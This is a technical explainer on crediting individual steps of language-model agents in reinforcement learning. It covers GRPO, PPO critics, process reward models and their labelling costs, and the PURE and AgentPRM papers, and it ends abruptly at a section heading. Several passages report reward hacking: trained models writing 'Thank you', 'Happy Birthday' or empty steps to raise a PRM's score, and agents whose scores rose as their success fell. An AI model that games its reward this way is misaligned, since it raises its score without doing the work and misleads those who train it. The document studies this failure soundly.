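# Trained process reward models and cheaper ways to credit an agent's steps: costs, methods and comparisons

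## What it means to credit one step of an agent's work

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment over several turns. It clicks a link, sends a search query or runs code, reads the result, and acts again until the task is over. Developers improve such agents with reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times and a training algorithm makes the behaviour that earned reward more probable. For most agent tasks, the reward is a single number given at the end, 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the algorithm has to determine which of the agent's many steps contributed to the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) trace the name to 1961.

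Crediting individual steps gets harder as tasks get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, puts agent attempts at 10 to 100 turns or more. One software-engineering set-up in the survey averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. One approach is to train a separate model, called a process reward model (PRM), to score every step. PRMs need step labels, which take money or computing time to produce, so since 2025 researchers have proposed cheaper estimates based on data that training already generates. Both approaches try to estimate the same few quantities, which can be defined with a small example.

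### States, actions and values

Suppose an agent is asked to buy a certain cotton T-shirt in size medium on a shopping site. It searches for the shirt and opens the right product page, but selects size large and presses "Buy". The purchase does not match the request, so the outcome reward R, the score for the whole attempt, is 0.

At each step t, the agent is in a state sₜ, which consists of the task, the current page and the relevant history. Its action aₜ is the text it generates and the resulting click or query. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the first search to the purchase. The policy, π(a|s), is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state.

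Work on mathematical reasoning often uses smaller steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats every token as an action and the text so far as the state, so the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state. An agent's next state also depends on something external, such as a website or a search engine, which can behave in ways the agent neither controls nor sees.

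Three definitions follow, where E stands for the average over many continuations by the current policy:

V(s) = E[R | s]

Q(s,a) = E[R | s, a]

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The state value V(s) is the expected reward from state s onward. If the reward is either 0 or 1, V(s) is the chance of success. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected reward after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the textbook versions, which add up all rewards from step t onward and may discount the later ones. With a single reward R at the end and no discount, that sum is R.

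Suppose the policy selects medium on the product page 75% of the time and succeeds in 90% of those attempts. The other 25% of the time it selects large and succeeds in only 10% of those attempts, when it notices the error before paying. The value of the page is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. Selecting medium has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.7 = +0.2, and selecting large has an advantage of 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.6.

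If the site always responds to a given click in the same way, Q(s,a) equals the value of the next state, so the credit for a step is the change in value it causes, V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). For the last step, the final reward replaces V(sₜ₊₁). If the site's response varies, the change in value from one attempt is a noisy sample of the advantage, but it is correct on average if V is correct. The table shows the credit for the four steps under this rule and two other rules that training algorithms use.

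| Step | V before | V after | Change in value | Outcome minus V before | GRPO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the shirt | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.82 |
| Open the right product | 0.5 | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.82 |
| Select size large | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.82 |
| Press "Buy" | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.82 |

The changes in value match where a human reader would place the blame. Pressing "Buy" makes the failure final, but it lowers the value by only 0.1 because the attempt was nearly lost by then. This kind of credit divides a fixed total, the outcome minus the starting value, among the steps. Here, the four changes add up to 0 − 0.4 = −0.4.

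That property matters when rewarding an agent for reaching good states. If each visit to the product page gave a reward of 0.7, the agent could raise its total by going back to the results and opening the page again. This is a simple case of reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing better work. If the reward is the change in value instead, going back subtracts 0.2 and returning adds 0.2, so the loop doesn't raise the total. The 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues cites an older proof that adding such differences to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

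### How rewards become updates

Most of the algorithms in use rest on the policy gradient. After a batch of attempts, the trainer moves the model's parameters in the direction

Σₜ wₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes action aₜ more probable. The weight wₜ determines how far to move, and a negative weight reverses the direction. Only the agent's own tokens contribute to the update. For example, *CriticSearch* (2025) masks out the text returned by the search engine when training a search agent.

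The simplest choice of weight is R itself. Failed attempts then contribute nothing, and every success makes all of its steps more likely, however easy the task was. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, which is a predicted reward. With a baseline of 0.4, a success weighs +0.6 and a failure −0.4. Subtracting the baseline does not change the average update as long as the baseline does not depend on the action, because action probabilities sum to 1 and so the average of b(s) ∇ log π(a|s) over the policy's actions is zero. It does reduce noise in the updates, so training needs fewer attempts to make the same progress.

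GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from other attempts at the same task. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where the policy wrote 64 answers to each mathematics question. Attempt i in a group of G receives the score

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

and every token in the attempt gets that same number as its weight. Say the agent tries to buy the T-shirt ten times and succeeds four times. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each step of a failed attempt scores −0.82 and each step of a successful one +1.22. In the failed attempt above, the sensible search and the wrong size receive an identical push downward. The division also gives extra weight to lopsided groups: a lone success among ten attempts scores +3. Some variants drop it for that reason, though Lambert points out the price, which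 is less weight on hard tasks where a rare success carries the most information. If all ten attempts fail, every score is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing about the task.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which normally relies on a critic, a network trained alongside the policy to predict V at every point. After each batch, the trainer adjusts the critic's predictions toward the rewards that followed and uses the predictions to compute advantages. One way to compute an advantage is to take the change in predicted value, which has little noise but includes any error in the critic's predictions. Another is to subtract the predicted value from the outcome, as in the fifth column of the table. This is right on average even with a bad critic, but it can be far off in a single attempt. For example, opening the correct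 product gets −0.5 because of a mistake one step later. Generalized advantage estimation, the subject of the 2015 paper, mixes the two methods with a parameter λ that runs from 0 (change in value) to 1 (outcome minus value).

Both algorithms also limit how far one batch can move the policy. They compute the ratio ρ of an action's new probability to its old one, and maximise the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A, where A is the advantage and clip keeps ρ between 1−ε and 1+ε. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops rewarding a lower probability of selecting large once that probability has fallen from 0.25 to 0.20. On seven simulated robot tasks, the 2017 paper reports an average score of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. The average without clipping is negative because of a collapse on one task. GRPO adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference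 policy, which is an earlier, fixed copy of the model.

GRPO's shared score can still credit the right action over enough attempts. The correct search turns up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, so the pushes upward eventually outweigh the pushes downward. This can take many attempts, because each action's effect is mixed with the effects of every other action in the trajectory, and the noise grows with the number of steps. Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly a hundred times worse for a 100-turn task than for a single-turn problem. This estimate comes from a scaling argument, not a measurement, so the factor of a hundred is uncertain, but it seems right that the ratio worsens as the number of turns grows.

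### Where researchers test this

A few environments recur in the literature. ALFWorld is a text-based simulated household where the agent does chores such as heating an object and putting it in the right place. WebShop is a simulated shopping site with more than 1.1 million products, where the agent must find and buy an item that fits a written request. Sokoban is a grid puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In search question answering, the agent writes queries to a search engine, reads the results and gives a final answer, which the trainer typically checks against a known answer.

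A critic's step-by-step credit does not reliably beat GRPO's single score on such tasks. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested both algorithms as baselines for their own method, which compares actions taken from the same state. They used two sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, groups of eight attempts for GRPO, and three runs of each experiment.

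| Success rate | PPO with critic | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.4% | 72.8% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion parameters | 80.4% | 77.6% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion parameters | 51.5% | 56.8% |
| WebShop, 7 billion parameters | 68.7% | 66.1% |

With the smaller model, GRPO scored 18 points higher than PPO on ALFWorld. With the larger model, PPO scored slightly higher, but the difference was smaller than the spread between runs. Feng and colleagues used the same settings for every algorithm, which may have suited PPO badly, so the results may not apply to critics in general. They do suggest that crediting single steps helps only if the underlying estimates are good, and that poor estimates can be worse than crediting all steps equally.

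### Correctness, value and baselines

Discussions of step-level training often conflate three numbers: a score for whether a step is correct, an estimate of a state's value, and a baseline for a whole prompt (the task as the agent first receives it).

A correctness score rates the step itself. The original PRMs for mathematics were trained on labels for each line of reasoning (correct, neutral or incorrect) and learned to predict them. Lambert notes that these labels do not necessarily show whether the solution as a whole is on the right path. On the shopping site, rereading the product description is a correct step, but it may leave the chance of success unchanged.

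A value estimate forecasts the results of one particular policy. Suppose training corrects the agent's size mistake, so that it always selects medium. The value of the product page rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the advantage of selecting medium falls from +0.2 to zero, and that of selecting large falls from −0.6 to −0.8. A correctness score would not change, because medium is still the correct size. Value estimates have to change with the policy, which is why PPO keeps refitting its critic and why a scorer trained once on an older policy's attempts can become inaccurate.

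An outcome reward model predicts whether an answer will turn out right. It resembles a critic because it makes a prediction at every token, but the two are trained on different data. A critic learns from the current policy's own attempts, while an outcome reward model learns from a fixed set of finished answers, with each answer's final label copied onto all of its tokens. Bad reasoning inside a successful answer therefore gets a good label. WebShop doesn't need an outcome reward model because the simulated site can check the purchase itself.

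A baseline for a whole prompt estimates V only at the first state. In the T-shirt task, that estimate is the mean reward of 0.4 over ten attempts. It is enough to separate attempts that went better than usual from those that went worse, but separating the effect of the search from that of the choice of size within one attempt takes values at several states along the way. A method that predicts the prompt's average reward can therefore save a trainer a good deal of computing without assigning any credit to individual steps.

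The term "process reward model" covers more than one of these categories. A developer can label a step by having the policy finish the task several times from that point and averaging the results, instead of judging whether the step is correct. The average is a Monte Carlo estimate of the step's action value, Q. If one of ten such rollouts after selecting size large ends in the right purchase, the label for that step is 0.1. Lambert would still call a model trained on such labels a PRM, but it predicts an action value, so it is a value estimator in the same sense as PPO's critic. Zhang's survey classes PRMs in general as one of several methods of credit assignment. It also cautions that the score from a PRM or a critic is a prediction, and that finding out whether a step really made the difference requires restoring the state before it, trying an alternative and comparing the outcomes.

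A developer who trains a PRM to predict Q and one who avoids PRMs may well want the same number. They disagree about how to get it, and about whether to collect labels, run extra rollouts or train another network when ordinary training may already have computed something close enough.

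## What a step label costs, from mathematics to agents

Researchers first trained PRMs on mathematics, where a solution is a short text and a program can check the final answer. They got step labels from human labellers, and later from rollouts, which complete the solution many times from each step. Most step labels still come from one of these sources, according to *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses a formal proof checker instead. Rollouts are practical for solutions of ten or twenty lines, but the compute they need grows with the square of the number of steps, and agents take many steps in environments that are slow and hard to reset.

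### Labels from people

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, describe how OpenAI collected PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematics solutions. Most of the labels came from a cycle that the team ran ten times:

1. A version of GPT-4 writes many solutions to each problem, one step per line.
2. The current PRM ranks the solutions, and the researchers pick the highest-ranked ones with a wrong final answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so a label there is likely to teach it something.
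3. A labeller, who sees the correct final answer but no worked solution, goes through the steps in order. A step is positive if it is correct and makes progress, neutral if it is correct but makes no progress, and negative otherwise.
4. The labeller stops at the first negative step.
5. The researchers retrain the PRM on all the labels so far.

Labellers had to pass a 30-question screening test by agreeing with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers continued to mix test questions into the work and removed people whose quality dropped. They collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. Discarding the quality-control labels and the steps that labellers could not finish left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

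When the resulting PRM chose among many attempts at each of 500 test problems, 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. Lightman and colleagues did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions. They estimated that a label on a convincing wrong answer was worth about 2.6 labels on random solutions. In that experiment, the large PRM replaced the human labellers, because collecting labels from people again would have cost too much.

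### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labellers with a second language model, called a completer. The completer receives the problem and the solution up to a given step, then writes N endings. A program compares each ending's final answer with the known one. The step's "soft" label is the fraction of endings that reach the known answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if any ending reaches it and 0 otherwise. If three of eight endings are right, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

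With N = 8, Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way. Even at five steps per solution, that comes to almost 18 million endings. They list the computing cost as a limitation but judge it far below the cost of human labels. To check quality, they labelled 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels from four endings were right 86% of the time. More endings made the hard labels less accurate, because a model sometimes reaches the right answer after a wrong step, and extra tries give it more chances to do so.

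Training with these step scores raised Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a harder set. Training with an outcome reward model instead raised it to 81.8% and 31.3%, so scoring each step added about two points. The PRM then became less useful for the improved model. Before training, using the PRM to choose among 256 solutions to each MATH problem gave 37.3% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After training, the PRM gave 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the original PRM was too weak to judge the stronger model. If so, a developer would have to pay for new labels as training goes on.

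Binary search reduces the number of rollouts needed to label a solution's steps. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced OmegaPRM, an algorithm that looks only for the first error in a solution with a wrong answer. It runs eight rollouts from the midpoint. If any of them reaches the right answer, the algorithm assumes that the first half is sound and searches the second half. Otherwise, it searches the first half. It keeps halving until one step is left. In one of the paper's examples, three checks are enough to mark step 7 as the error, because a quarter of the rollouts succeed after step 4, half succeed after step 6, and none succeed after step 7.

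For a solution of M steps with k rollouts per check, the search takes about k log₂ M rollouts instead of kM. OmegaPRM also stores its rollouts in a tree, so a failed rollout becomes another solution to search. It prioritizes failures that start from a state with a high success rate, since these contain mistakes the model could have avoided. With the same compute, Luo and colleagues collected 75 times as many data points as when they ran rollouts from every step (15 million compared with 200,000). They cut each solution into about 16 pieces, so halving alone reduces 16 checks to four, and the rest of the gain presumably comes from reusing rollouts. Many data points share their opening steps, so the factor of 75 probably overstates the gain in useful training data.

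### The cost for longer tasks

Suppose a trajectory has T steps and the trainer runs N rollouts from the state after each one. A rollout that starts after step t has about T − t steps left to take. The total is therefore

N × [(T−1) + (T−2) + … + 1] = N·T(T−1)/2 ≈ N·T²/2

Labelling a trajectory with T = 50 and N = 8 takes about 10,000 environment steps, or 200 times the trajectory's length. This ratio is N·T/2, so it doubles when tasks become twice as long.

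Binary search needs about log₂ T checks. If the average rollout covers half the trajectory, the total is N·T·log₂(T)/2. The table compares the two methods for N = 8, with the number of checks rounded up.

| Steps in trajectory | Environment steps to label every step | Environment steps to find the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 (40 times the trajectory) | 160 (16 times) |
| 50 | 10,000 (200 times) | 1,200 (24 times) |
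| 100 | 40,000 (400 times) | 2,800 (28 times) |

The software-engineering agent in Zhang's survey averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If the tokens are spread evenly over the turns, labelling every step of one attempt with eight rollouts per step would take about 34 million tokens.

At 50 steps, binary search needs about an eighth as many rollouts as estimating every step, but it finds only one turning point in a failed trajectory and doesn't give the trainer reliable values for most of the other steps. It also assumes that an attempt cannot recover after the first error, which is reasonable for a proof but not for many agent tasks. In the T-shirt example, the agent still succeeds 10% of the time after selecting size large. The chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, so more often than not the search would miss this error and select a later step.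 A hard label would also mark the wrong size as correct in those cases.

### What agents add to the cost

Restoring a partial mathematics solution only requires copying its text. For an agent, the environment also has to return to its earlier state. If the environment cannot save snapshots, the trainer has to replay the first t actions before each rollout, so every rollout takes T steps instead of T − t. This doubles the total to about N·T², or 20,000 environment steps in the example above. Replay also fails if the site has changed in the meantime.

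Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-GYM*, rule out real websites for this kind of training because of logins, rate limits and state that a trainer cannot reproduce or reset. They built 94 imitation web applications instead, each with an interface through which a program can load, inspect and reset the state. Together with 16 desktop applications, these support 32,112 tasks with automatic checks. This setup work, which comes before anyone labels a step, also includes writing the tasks. The researchers say an expert needs hours to write one by hand, so they had coding agents do it, using two virtual machines per task to build the starting and finished states.

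They then trained on 10,858 of the tasks, using only a final score for each attempt. If an attempt takes 50 steps, one attempt at every task takes about 540,000 environment steps, and labelling each of those steps with eight rollouts would take roughly another 109 million. At five seconds per step, the labelling would take about 17 years on one machine, or six days on a thousand. Both the attempt length and the speed are illustrative assumptions, and real values vary a lot. The trained agents learned to combine several actions in one call, which shortened their trajectories by 33–45%. Labelling every step of these shorter trajectories would take 55–70% fewer environment steps, because the number needed grows with the square of trajectory length.

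Some actions cannot be undone, so rollouts that could repeat them need a sandbox, even when the original attempt did not. For example, running eight rollouts from just before an agent presses "Buy" in a real online shop could place eight orders. Sending messages and deleting files raise the same problem.

Environments can also respond randomly. Suppose an agent sends a search query and gets an unusually good page of results by luck. Rollouts from that page estimate the value of the page, V, which includes the effect of that luck. To estimate the action value of the query, Q, the trainer has to restore the state before the query and resend the query for each rollout, so that good and bad results average out.

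A "correct" step is also harder to define for agents than in mathematics, where a labeller can check whether a line follows from the ones before it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of a single action is not clear-cut and that trainers have to estimate it from later outcomes. For example, a vague first query may waste a turn, or it may turn up the name the agent needs for a precise second query. Human labellers would often have to guess which will happen, so rollouts are the more natural source of labels.

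### How reliable rollout labels are

A few rollouts give a noisy estimate of the chance of success from a state. If the true chance is p, the average of N rollouts has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/N). For the product page in the T-shirt example, where p = 0.7, eight rollouts give a standard error of 0.16. A step's credit is noisier because it is the difference between two such estimates. Opening the right product raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.7, a credit of 0.2, but with eight rollouts from each state, the standard error of that difference is 0.24, which is larger than the credit itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 184 rollouts from each state.

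In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team consider labels from eight completions crude, but doubt that more completions would improve accuracy enough to justify generating them. *SCAN* (2025) reports that PRMs quickly overfit the noise in rollout labels, which limits the benefit of collecting more of them.

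Rollout labels also have systematic errors. The Qwen team trained PRMs on labels from different sources and tested them on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. The F1 score in the table combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on error-free ones. In the other test, the PRM picks one of eight solutions, and its score is the share of picks with the right answer.

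| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A 72-billion-parameter model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The human labels gave the best error detection with the fewest examples, but they cover different solutions from the other sets. The judge and Qwen's rollouts labelled the same solutions, so comparing them is cleanest, and the judge's labels were six points better at error detection. The ranking changes when the PRMs pick solutions, but the differences there are small, and a majority vote (66.2%) beat all four PRMs.

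Rollouts can label correct steps as wrong and wrong steps as correct. On hard problems, a completer may fail eight times from a correct step. This probably explains why the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts accepted 41% of the sound solutions to olympiad problems, while the one trained on human labels accepted 87%. A completer can also reach the right answer from a wrong step. In a test on solutions with right answers but faulty steps, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error 3.8% of the time on average, compared with 38.2% for one trained on human labels.

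Zhang and colleagues at Qwen combined two sources of labels by keeping only the solutions for which the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it performed about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

How much of this applies to agents depends on what the labels are for. ProcessBench tests whether steps are correct, but rollout labels estimate their value, as the Qwen researchers point out. People training agents usually want values, so for them a low ProcessBench score is weaker evidence against rollout labels. The noise is still a problem, and so is the choice of completer. Math-Shepherd used one fixed 7-billion-parameter model rather than the policy being trained.

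The same distinction, between judging correctness and estimating values, may help resolve a disagreement over hard and soft labels. Zhang and colleagues found hard labels clearly better once they had filtered the data. Luo and colleagues found the opposite in a small test, in which PRMs classified 70.1% of steps correctly with soft labels and 63.3% with hard ones. It seems unsettled which kind is better for judging correctness. Soft labels are the natural choice for estimating values, because a hard label discards the probability that the trainer wants to know.

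### DeepSeek's objections and a reply

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing its reasoning model R1 and set them aside. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. First, fine-grained steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, because labels from models may not be good enough and human labelling does not scale. Third, a PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding searches, but in large-scale reinforcement learning the benefits did not justify the extra computing. The paper adds that this failure does not prove the approach cannot work.

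The first of these objections mostly disappears for agents, because each turn is a ready-made step. The second is more serious than in mathematics, for the reasons above. The third applies to both.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) respond to the third objection in *Stop Summation*, arguing that reward hacking comes mainly from the way training adds up the PRM's scores. Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of all rewards from that step onward. Suppose a PRM scores the four steps of a solution 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, and the third step contains an error. The sums are 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, so even the faulty step gets a positive total before the trainer subtracts a baseline. A model can also raise the sum by writing more steps of a type that scores well. In one example from their training runs, the opening steps that planned the solution scored well and the calculations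 scored badly, so training on the sums pushed the model toward planning without solving the problem.

Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead of the sum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. In the example, the credits become −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 0. This follows a common way of using PRMs to choose between finished solutions, which is to judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step. To implement it, Cheng and colleagues replace each score rᵢ with

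rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/τ)

and then add up the new scores as usual. When τ is small, nearly all of the weight falls on the worst step. They set it to 0.1.

In one experiment, a PRM trained on PRM800K supplied the rewards for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. When the step scores were summed, training collapsed at the 25th update, and by the 80th the average over five mathematics benchmarks was around 30, down from 39.5 before training. When the lowest step score was used instead, training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The paper reports an average of 49.3 for this run, but its five listed scores average 48.3, the same as training on checked final answers alone. On one benchmark, training with the PRM reached the same accuracy as training on checked answers in about 30% as many updates. The best average, 53.3, came from combining the PRM with checked answers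 for a tenth of the problems.

The combination's average gain is less solid than it looks, because most of the five-point lead over checked answers alone comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. On two other base models, the combination led by 3.8 and 2.7 points, and the gains were spread more evenly. The collapse with summed scores is the stronger result, because it is so large and occurred with and without the checked answers.

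Using the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not stop it. In the run that used only the PRM, its scores rose around the 270th update while the share of right answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every PRM-only experiment. The model had learned to write things like "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right, so it scores such a step without information that the solution ends there. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the same failure with another PRM trained on labelled steps. A PRM trained without step labels took substantially longer to fail, but the model eventually learned to write a single step and stop. The problem also occurs with agents. In an experiment in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the PRM's scores kept rising after the agent's success rate had begun to fall.

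PURE therefore partly addresses DeepSeek's third objection, as long as the trainer can check some of the answers. It does little to reduce the cost of labels, since its PRM depends on the 800,000 labels OpenAI paid for.

The minimum also suits mathematics better than agent tasks. One wrong line can invalidate a proof, but an agent that selects the wrong size can go back and change it. Under PURE's rule, the correction gets no credit because it comes after the worst step. Crediting each step with the change in value would reward the correction and also remove the incentive to add steps. This requires value estimates for the agent's states, and getting them from fresh rollouts again takes a quadratic amount of compute.

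## Two reward models trained for agents, both called AgentPRM

A trainer can get value labels without fresh rollouts from every state by running many whole attempts, recording how each one ended and fitting a PRM to the results. This relies on the network to apply what it learns from one attempt to similar situations in others. Two research groups built PRMs for agents this way in 2025, and both chose the name AgentPRM. Sanjiban Choudhury of Cornell University presented one in February, in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, and Xi, Liao and colleagues presented the other in November, in *AgentPRM*. AgentPRM (Choudhury) and AgentPRM (Xi et al.) both predict the action value Q instead of judging whether a step is correct. Their results strongly support training a dedicated scorer, although the tests cover only simulated tasks of at most 30 steps.

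### Retraining the scorer along with the policy

AgentPRM (Choudhury) uses Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, for both the policy and the PRM. The policy first learns to imitate example solutions to ALFWorld's household tasks. It then goes through the following cycle three times:

1. The policy makes 10,000 attempts at the training games, with several attempts per game so that some states recur.
2. For each state and action, the trainer finds all the attempts that passed through that pair and averages their final rewards. The average is the target, Q̂(s,a), which lies between 0 and 1.
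3. The PRM learns to predict the targets.
4. The policy writes alternative responses to states stored from the attempts, and the PRM ranks them. Each update makes the higher-ranked response more probable than the lower-ranked one, while a penalty keeps the policy close to the one that made the attempts.

If ten attempts run the same search and open the same product page, and seven of them end in the right purchase, the target for opening that page is 0.7. No step needs its own rollouts. This policy takes about 15 steps per ALFWorld game, so labelling every step with eight fresh rollouts would use nearly 60 times as many environment steps.

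The drawback is that few targets are real averages. A state includes the whole history, so two attempts share one only if they were identical up to that point, and Choudhury notes that far fewer states come up more than once. For a pair that occurs once, the target is the result of that attempt, as it would be for an outcome reward model. Most of the averaging has to come from the network giving similar scores to similar situations, so in practice AgentPRM (Choudhury) is close to PPO's critic.

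The table shows success on 134 ALFWorld games that differ from the training games. In the third column, the policy writes 16 responses at each step and carries out the one that the most recent PRM scores highest.

| Policy | Success rate | Success with best of 16 | Actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 64.9% | 67.9% | 14.9 |
| After iteration 1 | 73.9% | 84.3% | 14.0 |
| After iteration 2 | 85.8% | 88.8% | 12.6 |
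| After iteration 3 | 88.1% | 91.0% | 12.7 |

The 3-billion-parameter policy ended well ahead of two much larger models that Choudhury tested with prompting alone, GPT-4o (65.7%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (76.1%). Most of the gain came in the first two iterations. The third added 2.3 points, or three games out of 134, which could be due to chance.

The paper has no run that trains the same policy on final rewards alone with GRPO or PPO, so some of the 23-point gain might have come from any form of reinforcement learning rather than from scoring steps. Two experiments suggest that the policy limited the first iteration more than the PRM did. A PRM can only score the responses the policy generates, and the early policy apparently generated too few good ones. With the same PRM and starting policy, drawing half of the stored states from a stronger expert agent raised the result from 73.9% to 82%.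 In the other experiment, prompting the policy to think of a strategy and explore raised it from 73.9% to 84%.

Choudhury also tried a variant called InversePRM, which uses 10,000 expert demonstrations for tasks with no defined reward. The PRM learns to tell the expert's steps from the agent's own, using the drop in predicted value from one step to the next, Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′), where γ is a discount factor. InversePRM reached a success rate of 82.8% after one iteration and 86.6% after two, compared with 63.4% for a policy that only imitated the same demonstrations. The demonstrations replace exploration, but they require an expert, which in this case already succeeded 91% of the time.

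### Why the scorer has to be retrained

A PRM learns from one policy's attempts, and training then changes that policy. In one run with a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, the success rate peaked at 82%, began to fall after about 400 training steps, and eventually reached 70%. The PRM's scores on validation data kept rising throughout.

Suppose successful shoppers in the first batch of attempts often read the reviews before buying, so the PRM scores reading reviews highly. Training makes the agent read more reviews, including in situations that the first batch did not cover, until it runs out of steps. The PRM was not trained on any such failures, so its scores stay high. The next iteration of the cycle collects new attempts that include these failures, which lowers the targets for reading yet another review. Because the PRM is most accurate on attempts similar to those it was trained on, the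 penalty in the fourth step keeps the policy close to the previous iteration's policy, not the original model.

Choudhury found no reliable way to detect the problem without running the agent in the environment and measuring its success rate. He trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, but all of their scores kept rising.

More data might also help, since a PRM trained on few attempts generalizes poorly. Choudhury meant to compare PRMs trained on 10,000 and 70,000 rollouts, but the paper shows the success rate and process score together only for the smaller set. The clearest benefit of the larger set appears in a different experiment. With 10,000 rollouts, success in one run dropped from 64% to 32% before recovering. Choudhury then took a reference policy that succeeds 65% of the time, estimated its state values from 70,000 rollouts, and gave its advantages half the weight in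 the PRM's targets, after which success rose steadily to 82%. Because both the amount of data and the targets changed, the experiment does not show that more rollouts alone prevent reward hacking.

It is also unclear how many rollouts the main result took. The paper gives 10,000 per iteration in its set-up, but a later table lists 70,000 for the same first-iteration result of 73.9%. The true number could therefore be up to seven times the first figure.

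### Promise and progress

Xi and colleagues at Fudan University and Ant Group want a PRM for agents to capture two quantities. "Promise" is the chance of eventual success after an action, Q(s,a). "Progress" is how much the action improved that chance, or the advantage. Their example is an agent that must log in before posting a comment. Going to the login page takes it away from the page where it will comment, but the step is necessary.

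An accurate Q would already cover this case. The advantage is Q minus the state's value, which is the same for every action in that state, so ranking actions by advantage or by Q gives the same order. A separate progress term can help only if it makes an imperfect PRM more accurate.

To compute progress, Xi and colleagues assume that the environment always responds to an action in the same way. In that case, the value of the current state equals the action value of the previous step, and

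A(sₜ,aₜ) = Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ) = Q(sₜ,aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁)

Let Mₜ be the PRM's prediction for step t and Q̂ₜ its label. The training loss has one part for promise and one for progress:

½(Mₜ − Q̂ₜ)² + β[(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Q̂ₜ − Q̂ₜ₋₁)]²

The experiments use β = 1. In the failed T-shirt purchase, the action values of searching, opening the right product and selecting size large are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1. Suppose the labels are accurate and a PRM predicts 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. Each prediction is 0.1 too high, but the changes between steps are right, so the progress part is zero. A PRM that predicts 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 has errors of the same size, so its promise part is the same, but the progress part adds a penalty because it gives no credit for opening the right product.

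The assumption of fixed responses holds for the simulated environments in the paper but not for a live search engine, which may return an unusually good page by luck. If that page raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, the formula credits the agent's next action with progress of +0.3, even if the action is average.

### Labels from temporal differences

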